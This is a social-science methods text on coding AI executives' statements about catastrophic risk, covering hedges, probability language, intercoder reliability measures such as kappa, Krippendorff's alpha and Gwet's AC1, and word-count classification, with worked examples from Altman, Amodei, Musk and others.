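The probability field should include the event being estimated, because journalists leave it out. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gave Musk's "(p)doom" as 10–20% and called Amodei's, at 10–25%, slightly higher, without saying what each man was estimating. Coders should also check that a number is an estimate at all. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman called a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome unacceptable. That figure is a limit on the risk he would tolerate, and he could set that limit whether he thought the actual risk was 1% or 30%.

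"Commitment" here is the linguistic term for how far speakers vouch for what they say. A promise to do something goes in the action field.

The action field needs concrete values because the popular terms are vague. "Pacing" became the usual term for slower AI development in September 2026, and two months later Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what it meant in practice. Each value can be marked for or against, since a speaker may support slowing down but oppose stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and, in the next sentence, said that developers need to slow down. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Coders should mark that promise as conditional and leave it out of any count of people calling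 for a halt.

An executive can call for slower development without expressing concern about catastrophe. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle, Altman argues that pacing is worth its downsides because it would maintain confidence in American companies. The report also mentions keeping models under human control. Only a claim about losing control belongs in the catastrophic risk field.

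### Why "not about risk" differs from "denies the risk"

Suppose coders label 100 sentences about AI from each of two executives. The head of company A warns of catastrophe in 10 sentences and talks about products in the other 90. The head of company B warns of catastrophe in 10, dismisses the danger in 40 and talks about products in 50.

| How coders treat denials | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
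| Count them as "not about risk": warnings as a share of all sentences | 10% | 10% |
| Keep them separate: warnings as a share of sentences about risk | 100% | 20% |
| Keep them separate: sentences about risk as a share of all sentences | 10% | 50% |

A codebook with only "warns" and "everything else" makes the two executives look identical, even though B talks about the danger five times as often as A and mostly rejects it. Treating every sentence without a warning as a denial is just as bad, because coders would then record 90 denials for A, who never denied the risk.

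The Manifesto Project gives opposition its own category and reserves 000 for text that fits no category. A study of executives also has to distinguish a third case, in which there is no text to code. Researchers should code Liang Wenfeng's silence as missing, because a zero would place him among the deniers or in the middle of the scale, depending on how they defined the scale.

### What each kind of hedge does

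Linguists have studied hedging since the early 1970s, when George Lakoff wrote about words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. In *On Hedging in Physician-Physician Discourse* (1982), a study of doctors talking to one another in a hospital, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk distinguished two kinds of hedge. The first changes the content of a claim, so "sort of blue" describes a different colour from "blue". The second keeps the content but reduces the speaker's responsibility for it, either by presenting it as an opinion ("I think") or by attributing it to somebody else ("according to her").

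A speaker can hedge a warning by giving the outcome a low probability or by not endorsing the claim, and the distinction matters. Someone who says "There is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" is firmly asserting a small chance. Someone who says "Some people think AI will kill everyone" is describing a much worse prospect without endorsing it. A single scale from strong to weak would put both statements near the bottom, even though they are hedged in different ways.

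| Hedge | Example | What it does | Effect on the commitment field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | AI progress "could go very badly" (Altman, 2026) | Turns a prediction into a possibility | Qualified |
| Condition | "if this technology goes wrong" (Altman, 2023) | Limits the claim to some circumstances | Qualified |
| Attribution | "concerns have been raised" (Anthropic's prospectus) | Passes the claim to someone else | Distanced, unless the speaker endorses it |
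| Vague quantity | "some chance – above zero" (Musk, 2023) | Leaves the size of the risk open | Qualified |
| Personal framing | "it's my worry that" (Amodei, 2026) | Presents the claim as a feeling or guess | Qualified |
| Paired benefit | A warning next to a promise of cures | Changes the impression and leaves the claim alone | None; coders mark the pairing |

Coders tick every type of hedge that applies, but they should not add them up, because "might possibly" is hardly weaker than "might" and a fluent speaker uses more hedges than a blunt one. Recording the types separately lets a researcher check whether a finding depends on one of them. Six types are probably enough. The Manifesto Project's coders created more than 80 extra subcategories for countries moving to democracy, and the project had to merge 30 of them back because they were almost empty.

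Some conditions weaken a statement much more than others. "If we get this wrong" leaves open the possibility that everyone gets it right, while "if AI keeps improving" barely weakens a statement when the speaker plainly expects AI to keep improving. Coders should therefore record whether the speaker presents the condition as likely, and write "can't tell" when the text doesn't make this clear.

"I think" is hard to code in speech because people use it out of habit. A workable rule is to ignore "I think" and "I believe" and count only phrases that express a guess or a fear, such as "I suspect" or "my worry is". English speakers also routinely say "I don't think it is" when they mean "I think it isn't". For example, Altman told Fortune, in the interview Oreskovic reported, "I don't think we're currently at a place" where developers could push much further on capabilities without more progress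 on safety. Coders should not treat his "don't think" as doubt, because he was giving the opinion that developers should not push much further yet.

### Putting numbers to probability words

Research on how people read words like "likely" and "some chance" is a strong argument against converting them to numbers such as 70% and 10%. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

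Readers often misjudge hedged statements even when they have definitions. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Many gave figures well below 90% for "very likely", even with the definitions in front of them. Executives don't publish definitions, so a coder who converts their words into probabilities would mostly be recording their own interpretation.

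Probability words also have a positive or negative slant. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a medical treatment either as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. People assigned similar probabilities to the two phrases but were far more willing to recommend the treatment after reading "some possibility".

Musk told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and added that they could become very small. Numerically, both phrases mean that the risk is more than nothing, but Musk's draws attention to the danger while Amodei's leads into a reassurance.

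Coders should therefore leave the probability field blank for both statements and record the direction under position. If researchers need numbers for verbal warnings, they can ask a panel of readers what probability each phrase suggests and publish the full distribution of answers. Those answers describe how audiences interpret an executive's words, which is useful but different from the executive's own estimate.

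### Statements that warn and reassure

Amodei's November passage is a good test of competing coding rules. After "precisely zero", it continues, "But with the right choices, we can make them very small."

One option is to code the passage by its strongest warning. The passage then counts as affirming the risk, but so does nearly everything else Amodei has written, so the coding can't detect a change in how much he reassures. Another option is the Manifesto Project's fallback rule, under which coders choose the most important concern. Here, the word "but" suggests that the reassurance is Amodei's main point. However, coders will often disagree about main points, and those who know a speaker's reputation will be tempted to rely on it.

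A "mixed" label is easier to apply consistently, but most statements by the more worried executives would receive it, including both "this will probably go well, though I can't rule out disaster" and "this may end in disaster, though I hope not".

When a passage both affirms and minimises a risk, splitting it works best. Coders record the two claims separately, attach the condition ("with the right choices") to the minimising claim, and link the pair. A researcher can then count the claims individually or count each linked pair together. Splitting takes longer, and someone who reassures in three sentences will produce more claims than someone who does it in one. Giving each passage the same total weight, however many claims it contains, removes most of that imbalance.

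Coders treat claims about benefits differently from reassurances. "AI could cure most major diseases" doesn't address whether AI is dangerous, so coders mark it as not about catastrophic risk. If it appears in the same sentence as a warning or in the next one, they also mark the pairing. Amodei's September essay opens with a paragraph on medicine, growth and democracy before turning to risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found this habit frustrating and objected that Amodei asserts a good outcome without arguing for it. That criticism of the essays may be fair, but a coder who marked the warnings down for it would be scoring their presentation. Marking the pairing lets a researcher check whether Amodei does this more than other executives.

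In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) read the November essay as implying that the right choices within one country would probably be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland acknowledged that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so and based the reading on how little Amodei writes about international coordination. The suspicion is reasonable, but Amodei also repeats his call in the essay for the United States to seek coordination with China. Under the ban on inference, coders should record the condition in Amodei's words and leave open what it requires.

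### Eight quotations coded

The table applies these rules to eight remarks. A dash means that the field does not apply.

| Speaker and occasion | Words | Catastrophic risk | Position | Probability | Commitment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate, 2023 | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Unspecified | Affirms | Blank | Qualified: condition, modal | None |
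| Musk, Saudi summit, 2024 | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Unspecified | Affirms | 10–20%, "goes bad", no deadline | Firm | None |
| Pichai, Paris summit, 2025 | "The biggest risk could be missing out" | No | – | – | – | None |
| Altman, Congress, 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" | No | – | – | – | Against regulation |
| Amodei, essay, September 2026 | "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (in 6–12 months) | Named | Affirms | Blank | Qualified: modal, personal framing | None |
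| Altman, X, September 2026 | "two ways AI progress could go very badly" | Named | Affirms | Blank | Qualified: modal | None |
| Altman, X, September 2026 | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | No | – | – | – | For slowing |
| Amodei, essay, November 2026 | "with the right choices, we can make them very small" | Named | Minimises | Blank | Qualified: condition, modal, vague quantity | None |

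Two careful coders could easily disagree about Pichai's remark in Paris, which called missing out the biggest risk. One would code it as "minimises", reasoning that it ranks catastrophe below missing out. The other would say that Pichai never mentioned catastrophe. The codebook should count a ranking only if the speaker names the lower-ranked danger, either in the claim or in the sentences around it. Under this rule, Pichai's remark is not about catastrophic risk. Since the argument for "minimises" is decent, the researcher should check whether Pichai's score changes much under that reading.

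In Musk's percentage estimate, "goes bad" could mean extinction or a flood of fraud. A coder who remembers Musk's other warnings would choose "named", but that memory isn't evidence about this remark. The Future of Life Institute quotes only a fragment. Coders may use the surrounding sentences to work out what a phrase refers to, so the full recording could justify changing the code. Giving a number is not in itself a hedge, because the speaker is stating the uncertainty openly, but the recording might also contain a "maybe" that would change the commitment from firm to qualified.

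Taken literally, Altman's 2023 sentence to Congress means little more than that things can go wrong if they go wrong. Its force comes from the words "quite wrong". Coders label the harm "unspecified" because he named no particular harm, and his remark in the same answer about significant harm to the world doesn't change that.

A keyword search of Altman's 2025 remarks would pick out "disastrous", but he was describing a disaster for American leadership in AI. Some coders would also infer from his opposition to government approval that he can't be very worried about catastrophe. The rules forbid this weak inference because people oppose regulation for many reasons, including a belief that it won't work. According to the Institute, Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing and external audits in 2023, and two years later he argued against requiring government approval. The action field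 therefore gives good evidence that his policy position changed, provided that coders record the exact measure each time, since licensing a company is different from approving each product.

**Amodei's swarm.** One coder might call a swarm's takeover of the internet a very large cybercrime, especially as Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, while another might call it a loss of human control. The codebook should settle this in advance with an example showing that AI systems acting outside human control on the scale of a whole society count as catastrophic, whatever the financial cost. The "6–12 months" is a date and must stay out of the probability field. Amodei also wrote "could be capable of", which is a claim about what a swarm might be able to do, not a prediction that one will do it.

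News reports tend to lose these details. In *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that rogue swarms "could take over the internet in as little as six months". That version omits Amodei's "it's my worry", turns a claim about capability into one about an event, and keeps only the earlier date. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, kept the full range and the claim about capability, but added that this might happen "unless" companies spent more time on safeguards. Neither version would get the same hedge codes as the essay.

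Taken alone, Altman's phrase "two ways" would be coded "unspecified". According to Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, the post went on to say that humans could lose control of AI, or that AI could concentrate enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country. "Two ways" refers directly to these dangers, so the coder may use them and choose "named". Coders could still disagree about the second danger, because a dictatorship need not kill anyone or escape human control. The best solution is to record the kind of catastrophe next to "named" and give concentrated power its own entry. Otherwise the coding would not distinguish executives who worry mainly about the wrong people controlling AI from those who worry that nobody will control it.

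**Agreeing with Amodei.** *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply on X, in which he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace development. That claim belongs in the action field. Amodei's essay contains many warnings, but a coder should not mark the reply as one, because Altman mentioned no danger. The essay does show what "pace" means here, since Amodei wrote that developers must slow down and that pacing did not mean halting. This fits Altman's own explanation that weekend, when ABC7 quoted him as saying that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Altman also promised in the reply to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic had, so the full post yields a second claim, in favour of outside checks.

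Musk's response was shorter. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that he posted "Dario is right". A generous coder would code Musk as agreeing with the whole essay, including the swarm and the 6–12 months, while a strict one would code nothing. A sensible compromise is to code a bare endorsement as support for only the main recommendation of the text it refers to, which here is to slow down, and to mark the code as borrowed. The researcher can then check whether Musk's results change without the borrowed codes.

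## Human coders and how to measure their agreement

A codebook is useful only if people who didn't write it can apply it and reach the same labels. Intercoder reliability measures how much they agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In their survey of such measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio describe reliability as a precondition for showing that a coding scheme is valid. But agreement alone is not enough to show validity. In the lecture slides *Day 3*, Benoit (2011) gives the example of coding every passage as "Economic growth: positive", which would produce perfect agreement but worthless data.

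### From training to the final round

A study needs at least two coders, and three are better, because when two disagree, the third code often shows which reading is unusual. None of them should have written the codebook, since its author can fill its gaps from memory. In training, the coders work through a few dozen practice statements with the researcher and discuss every difference. These statements should come from outside the sample.

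In the pilot, the coders label the same 50 to 100 statements separately and don't discuss them until everyone has finished. The researcher then calculates agreement for each field and reads every disagreement. Some will be slips, such as overlooking a "not". Others will expose a gap in the rules, which the researcher fills with a new rule and an example. A few will come from statements that people can reasonably read in two ways.

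After the coders revise the rules, they need new statements to code, because they remember how they settled the old ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts for whether the speaker discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules for mixed cases, and recoded the same texts, which raised alpha to 0.64. Outsiders coding new texts would probably have agreed less, because they would not have written the rules or seen the texts before.

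The cycle ends when new rules stop resolving disagreements. The coders then label a final random set under fixed rules, and the study reports the agreement from that round. Each coder's batches should mix executives and years at random. Otherwise, a coder who grows stricter over two months could make an executive seem less alarmed over time. Giving coders some statements they have already labelled, without telling them, will reveal such drift. Coders should also work without speakers' names where possible.

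Online crowd workers are a poor substitute for trained coders here. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same codebooks to 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three researchers considerably less than recent language models did.

Coders also have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. Benoit (2012) reports in *Day 6*, a set of slides, that when Manifesto Project coders split the same test document into quasi-sentences, the number of quasi-sentences had a standard deviation of 19. For executives' statements, one person can split the sentences into claims and another can check the splits before anyone labels the claims. The coders then label identical units, and the researcher can report disagreements about splitting separately from disagreements about labels.

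### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 statements is about catastrophic risk.

| | Coder B: catastrophic | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: catastrophic | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: not | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of statements, here 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

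κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the coders would reach if each kept their own proportion of each label but assigned the labels at random. Both would choose "catastrophic" 0.07 × 0.07 of the time and "not" 0.93 × 0.93 of the time, which adds up to 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

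α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) simplifies alpha for two coders and two labels to 1 − (n − 1)d ÷ (n₀n₁), where n is the total number of codes, d is the number of statements on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the counts of each label. The example has 200 codes, 6 disagreements, 186 "not" labels and 14 "catastrophic" labels, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 6) ÷ (186 × 14), or about 0.54.

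Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here because the two coders used each label at the same rate. They differ more when one coder uses a label much more often than the other, since kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the two coders' frequencies.

Both figures are far below 94% because catastrophic statements are rare. If the coders had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 87 of the 100 statements, almost always because both chose "not". They agreed on 94, which is 7 more than chance out of a possible 13. When one coder marks a statement as catastrophic, the other does so only four times in seven. If the coders had instead agreed on 47 catastrophic statements and 47 others, agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

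Real studies show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues coded texts from 14 political science studies. In the four where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45. They agreed 90% of the time on a task about commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37, and only 72% of the time on one about gun control, where alpha was slightly higher at 0.41.

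Small samples make the problem worse. If the coders in the example had agreed on just one more catastrophic statement, kappa would have risen from 0.54 to 0.64. The 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so 100 statements are too few to tell whether these coders are good or bad. With 500 statements in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.15 on either side of the estimate.

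### Gwet's AC1

Some statisticians think kappa is flawed because it can be as low as 0.54 when coders agree on 94% of statements. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed a coefficient called AC1 that avoids this result. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that coders agree by chance only on cases where they guess, and that they guess less when one label dominates. With two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of statements that the coders mark as catastrophic. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, and AC1 is 0.93.

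The case for AC1 is that the coders agreed on 90 ordinary statements, some of which may have required real judgement. Kappa also depends on how common a label is. Coders of constant skill will usually get a lower kappa on an executive who seldom mentions catastrophe than on one who often does, which makes it hard to compare kappas between executives.

The argument against AC1 is that a rare label can still be hard to apply. Coders might guess at every hedged warning and still find few warnings. Suppose one coder marks seven statements as catastrophic and the other, who has stopped paying attention, marks none. They agree on 93%, kappa is zero, alpha is slightly negative, and AC1 is 0.92. Such a high value makes AC1 unsuitable for a study meant to find warnings, because the second coder found none.

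Vach and Gerke (2023) concluded that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa. Kappa compares observed agreement with an expected rate of agreement (0.87 in the example), while AC1 compares it with what amounts to an expected rate of disagreement (0.13). A study of executive statements can report AC1 alongside alpha, but it should not judge AC1 by thresholds meant for alpha or kappa.

A better remedy is for the researcher to add statements warning of catastrophic risk to the reliability set and report how many were added. Alpha will then measure agreement on a set with a larger share of these warnings, so the researcher should also report alpha for an ordinary random sample.

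### Which form of alpha to use

Alpha works with any number of coders and several kinds of data. The nominal form, for named categories, counts every mismatch equally. The ordinal form, for ordered ratings, gives more weight to a mismatch when more of the codes fall between the two ranks. For numbers, the interval form uses the squared difference, and the ratio form divides the difference by the sum of the two numbers before squaring it. Confusing 1% with 11% and confusing 50% with 60% are equal errors in the interval form, but the first is a much larger error in the ratio form.

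Krippendorff applied all four forms of alpha to one set of codes from four coders. Alpha was 0.74 in the nominal form, 0.82 in the ordinal, 0.85 in the interval and 0.80 in the ratio. Researchers should therefore choose the form before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the highest alpha.

| Field | Suitable form of alpha |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Nominal |
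| Position | Nominal for all four values; ordinal for "affirms", "minimises" and "denies" |
| Stated probability | Nominal for whether the speaker gives a number; ratio for the number |
| Commitment | Nominal, because "qualified" and "distanced" are different kinds of hedge |
| Action called for | Nominal, calculated separately for each action |

Alpha also allows for missing codes, which matters when only one coder reads Chinese or a coder leaves halfway through. If three of four coders label a statement, the calculation uses those three codes, and it drops any statement with only one code because there is nothing to compare. This works well when codes are missing for practical reasons. If coders skip the hard statements, alpha will be too high, so they should have a "can't tell" code and not be allowed to skip.

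An empty probability field is not a missing code. It records that the speaker gave no number, and coders can disagree about that.

Position and commitment apply only to some statements, so their reliability should be tested on a separate set of a few hundred claims that the researcher has already identified as being about catastrophe. In the example, both coders would have recorded a position for just four statements, far too few for a useful alpha. Including the other 96 as "not applicable" would not help, because it would mix agreement about the topic with agreement about the position.

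Researchers can calculate Krippendorff's alpha with existing software. Freelon's online tool, ReCal OIR, computes the ordinal, interval and ratio forms, and the *krippendorffsalpha* package for the programming language R computes those three and the nominal form.

### What coding errors did to party positions

Almost every programme in the Manifesto Project's data had been coded once, by one person, so nobody could tell how far another coder would have differed. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) tested this in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* by asking the project's trained coders to label two sample texts, one British and one from New Zealand, that were already split into quasi-sentences. According to Benoit's 2012 slides, 17 coders labelled the British text and 12 labelled the New Zealand text.

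The researchers compared the coders with one another and with the project's own "gold standard" coding. For each category, they estimated how often coders assigned its passages to a different one, then worked out how those errors would affect the project's left–right scale. They concluded that misclassification was a "serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its coding scheme.

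The left–right scale subtracts the percentage of a programme in 13 left-wing categories from the percentage in 13 right-wing ones, so it can run from −100 to 100. In one set of test results in Benoit's slides, the official coding scored 25.2 and the median coder's scored 5.96. An error of that size would make a clearly right-leaning programme look roughly centrist.

Random mistakes tend to pull scores towards the middle. Suppose 40% of a programme is right-wing and 10% is left-wing, so its score, right minus left, is 30. If coders assign a fifth of the passages at random, evenly between left and right, the score falls to 24. On a scale that subtracts executives' reassurances from their warnings, the scores of the most and least worried executives would likewise move towards the middle, and the differences between them would look smaller than they are.

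Volkens, the handbook's author, set the gold standard alone, so some of the coders' "errors" may be defensible alternative readings. Such disagreement still casts doubt on the published scores, because a party's position should not depend on which trained coder read its programme. A codebook with a handful of values in each field leaves coders less room for error than a choice among 56 categories, but hedged warnings are also harder to interpret than most campaign promises.

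### Thresholds

Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept values from 0.667 to 0.80 for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff popularised these thresholds, which come from a 1969 study of violence on American television that he co-wrote. For kappa, researchers often cite J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 labelled 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

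By these standards, the agreement between the coders in the example is "moderate" and fails Krippendorff's test. Most of the coders in Nakamura and colleagues' replications also fail it, with alpha reaching 0.80 in only one of 14 tasks. Those coders were untrained, however, and a trained team should do better.

Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) report in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that research teams in most fields revise their categories until reliability reaches about 70–80% and then ignore the remaining disagreements. They show that this is unsafe unless agreement is nearly perfect, because researchers usually want to know the share of texts in each category, and errors can distort that share even when coders mostly agree.

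The distortion can be large when warnings are rare. Suppose 5% of an executive's statements are warnings, and two coders each label 95% of warnings and 95% of other statements correctly, making their mistakes independently. They will agree about 90% of the time, but each will report that 9.5% of the statements are warnings. This is almost double the true share, because their false alarms among the many ordinary statements outnumber the warnings they miss. Averaging the two estimates doesn't help, because both are too high. Kappa would be about 0.45, which is low enough to suggest a problem that percent agreement would not reveal.

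Thresholds are also a problem because the agreement a study needs depends on how the data will be used. An alpha of 0.70 may be good enough to show that Amodei warns of catastrophe far more often than Zuckerberg, but not to show that Altman's warnings fell by a few points in a year. Thresholds also encourage researchers to merge categories or add arbitrary rules just to reach them. Still, a score below the threshold is a useful signal to go back to the codebook. If alpha for a field stays below 0.667 after several rounds, the study should not base a main conclusion on that field.

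### When a statement has two reasonable readings

Careful coders could disagree about Nadella's remark that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem". One could mark the position as "affirms", because he takes a loss of control seriously. Another could choose "takes no position", because he never says that it could happen. A third might hear "a real problem" as a mild phrase for a catastrophe and choose "minimises". The researcher could add a rule to make coders agree, but they would only be agreeing on one of several reasonable answers.

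Nakamura and colleagues found evidence that much of the disagreement between coders comes from the texts. They compared labels from 13 language models with those of one of three human coders. In the more reliable tasks, agreement was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where they differed. If the coders' disagreements were mostly careless slips, the models would not have had so much more trouble with the same texts. Some contested texts may still not be ambiguous, because a passage with only one sensible reading can confuse both people and models.

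*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, distinguishes four possible causes of disagreement between coders: how hard an item is for everyone, how each coder interprets it, each coder's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses. Rereading can correct lapses, but the other causes call for different treatment.

**Forcing a consensus.** Coders can discuss each disagreement until they settle on one label, or take a majority vote. Discussion is the best way to catch lapses, and a single label per statement is easy to analyse. But the most senior or stubborn coder may win the argument, and voting exaggerates small differences. If five coders split 3–2 in favour of "warning" on all ten of one executive's hedged statements and 3–2 against on all ten of another's, a majority vote records 100% warnings for the first executive and none for the second.

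**Keeping the distribution of codes.** The researcher can instead record the share of coders who chose each label, which gives those two executives 60% and 40%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), on training image and text classifiers, argues that majority votes discard information about real differences in judgement. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) calculates each label's share from only the coders who labelled the item, so an absent coder doesn't count as a "no". Simple methods may also be enough for training a classifier. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison in which using the vote shares, or treating each coder's label as a separate example, worked better than more complicated approaches.

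Vote shares count a careless slip as a reasonable reading, and they are informative only with several coders. With two coders, the share can only be 0, 50% or 100%. Five coders would give a finer scale, but each would have to code the roughly 1,200 sentences about catastrophic risk in the sampling plan, producing about 6,000 sets of codes in total.

**Modelling coder severity.** Some coders need stronger wording than others before they call a statement a warning. A statistical model can estimate this severity along with the strength of each statement. In a simple version, the log-odds that a coder marks a statement as a warning equal the statement's strength minus the coder's severity. If a statement has strength 0, a lenient coder (severity −1) would mark it as a warning 73% of the time and a strict coder (severity +1) 27% of the time. The model can then adjust for an executive whose statements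 went mostly to strict coders.

The correction works only if the coders' assignments overlap. If one person codes all of Altman's statements and another codes all of Amodei's, no model can separate differences between the coders from differences between the executives. The simple version also assumes that a coder is equally severe with everyone, so it will miss a coder who is more severe only with Musk. And it measures severity relative to the other coders, so it can't detect when the whole team is alarmist.

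For most studies, the best plan is to correct lapses through discussion, keep every coder's considered label, and analyse the vote shares. A severity model is worth adding when many coders each label only part of the sample. With just two or three coders, it is simpler to show how much the result could change. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the share of warnings twice, once counting every ambiguous text as "no" and once counting each as "yes". In the 100-statement example, if all six disputed statements are ambiguous, between 4% and 10% are about catastrophic risk. If rereading shows that two of the six were lapses, and that one should be "yes" and the other "no", the range narrows to 5% to 9%.

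### What a study should report

A study should report alpha separately for each field. Krippendorff designed alpha to evaluate one variable at a time, and a pooled figure can hide low agreement in one field. Suppose alpha is 0.95 for stated probability, 0.85 for catastrophic risk and 0.45 for commitment. The average of 0.75 looks respectable, but a claim that an executive has begun to hedge more would depend entirely on the commitment field, where alpha is only 0.45.

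*HebID* (2025), a study of social identities in Hebrew political texts, is a good model for reporting agreement. It lists percent agreement and kappa for each of 12 identities, based on 304 sentences that two of its authors coded. The averages are 96.1% and 0.77. "Ultra-Orthodox", the rarest label in the data, has the highest percent agreement (98.7%) but one of the lowest kappas (0.71). Readers could not see this contrast from the averages or the percentages alone.

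The study should report each alpha with its confidence interval, the form of alpha used, the percent agreement, and the number of statements that received each label. These figures must come from the coders' separate labels in the final round, before any discussion. Readers also need to know who the coders were, how they trained, whether they could see speakers' names, and how many times the researcher revised the rules. If each executive has enough statements, calculating alpha for each one will show whether coders found one person's hedging harder to interpret than another's. Publishing every coder's original labels along with the agreed ones lets other researchers redo the analysis and treat the disputed statements differently.

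## Classifying statements by word counts, sentiment, stance and language model

Three people can code the roughly 1,200 sentences about catastrophic risk in the sampling plan. The plan also yields about 11,300 sentences for measuring salience, and a study with more executives or more years would soon have too many to code by hand. Researchers therefore use software for much of the labelling, from simple programs that count words to elaborate ones that apply the whole codebook.

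Three sentences show what each method can and can't pick up. The third is invented.

| Sentence | Position | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Affirms | Qualified |
| Amodei, 2026: "with the right choices, we can make them very small" ("them" means risks) | Minimises | Qualified |
| Invented: "I'm delighted that so many brilliant colleagues share my worry that AI could kill us all" | Affirms | Qualified |

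### Word counts

A dictionary method counts how often words from a fixed list appear in a text. It costs almost nothing to run, anyone can repeat it exactly, and readers can inspect every match. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) applied this method to 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The study grouped related words, so "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one.

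| Word group | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of "safe" and its variants in OpenAI's articles rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024. These raw counts also rise when a company publishes more. If the articles had contained 40,000 words in 2022 and 430,000 in 2024, the rate would have been 1.6 mentions per thousand words in both years. The whole increase would reflect a change in what OpenAI wrote about only if the volume of text had stayed the same. A study of executives should adjust for length and also report the share of documents that use the term, because one long safety report can contain dozens of mentions.

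Comparing two words within the same year controls for how much OpenAI published. OpenAI used "safe" about as often as "alignment" in 2022 and 17 times as often in 2024, so its vocabulary did change. The low count for "ethics" is also convincing, since only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of the word. Wilfley and colleagues also find "significant ethics washing", meaning that the company uses ethical language to protect its reputation. Word counts are weak evidence for this claim about conduct and motive.

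Counts also mix up different meanings of a word. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Some of the 2019 mentions of "safe" refer to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released for research. And a count doesn't distinguish "our model is safe" from "no one knows how to make this safe."

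A word list containing "risk", "danger", "catastrophe", "extinction" and "kill" would match only the invented sentence. Altman used none of these words, and Amodei used the pronoun "them" instead. Adding "wrong" would catch Altman's warning, but also every remark about a chatbot getting an answer wrong. Researchers should therefore not use a word list to pick out sentences about catastrophic risk, because hedged warnings are among those it is most likely to miss.

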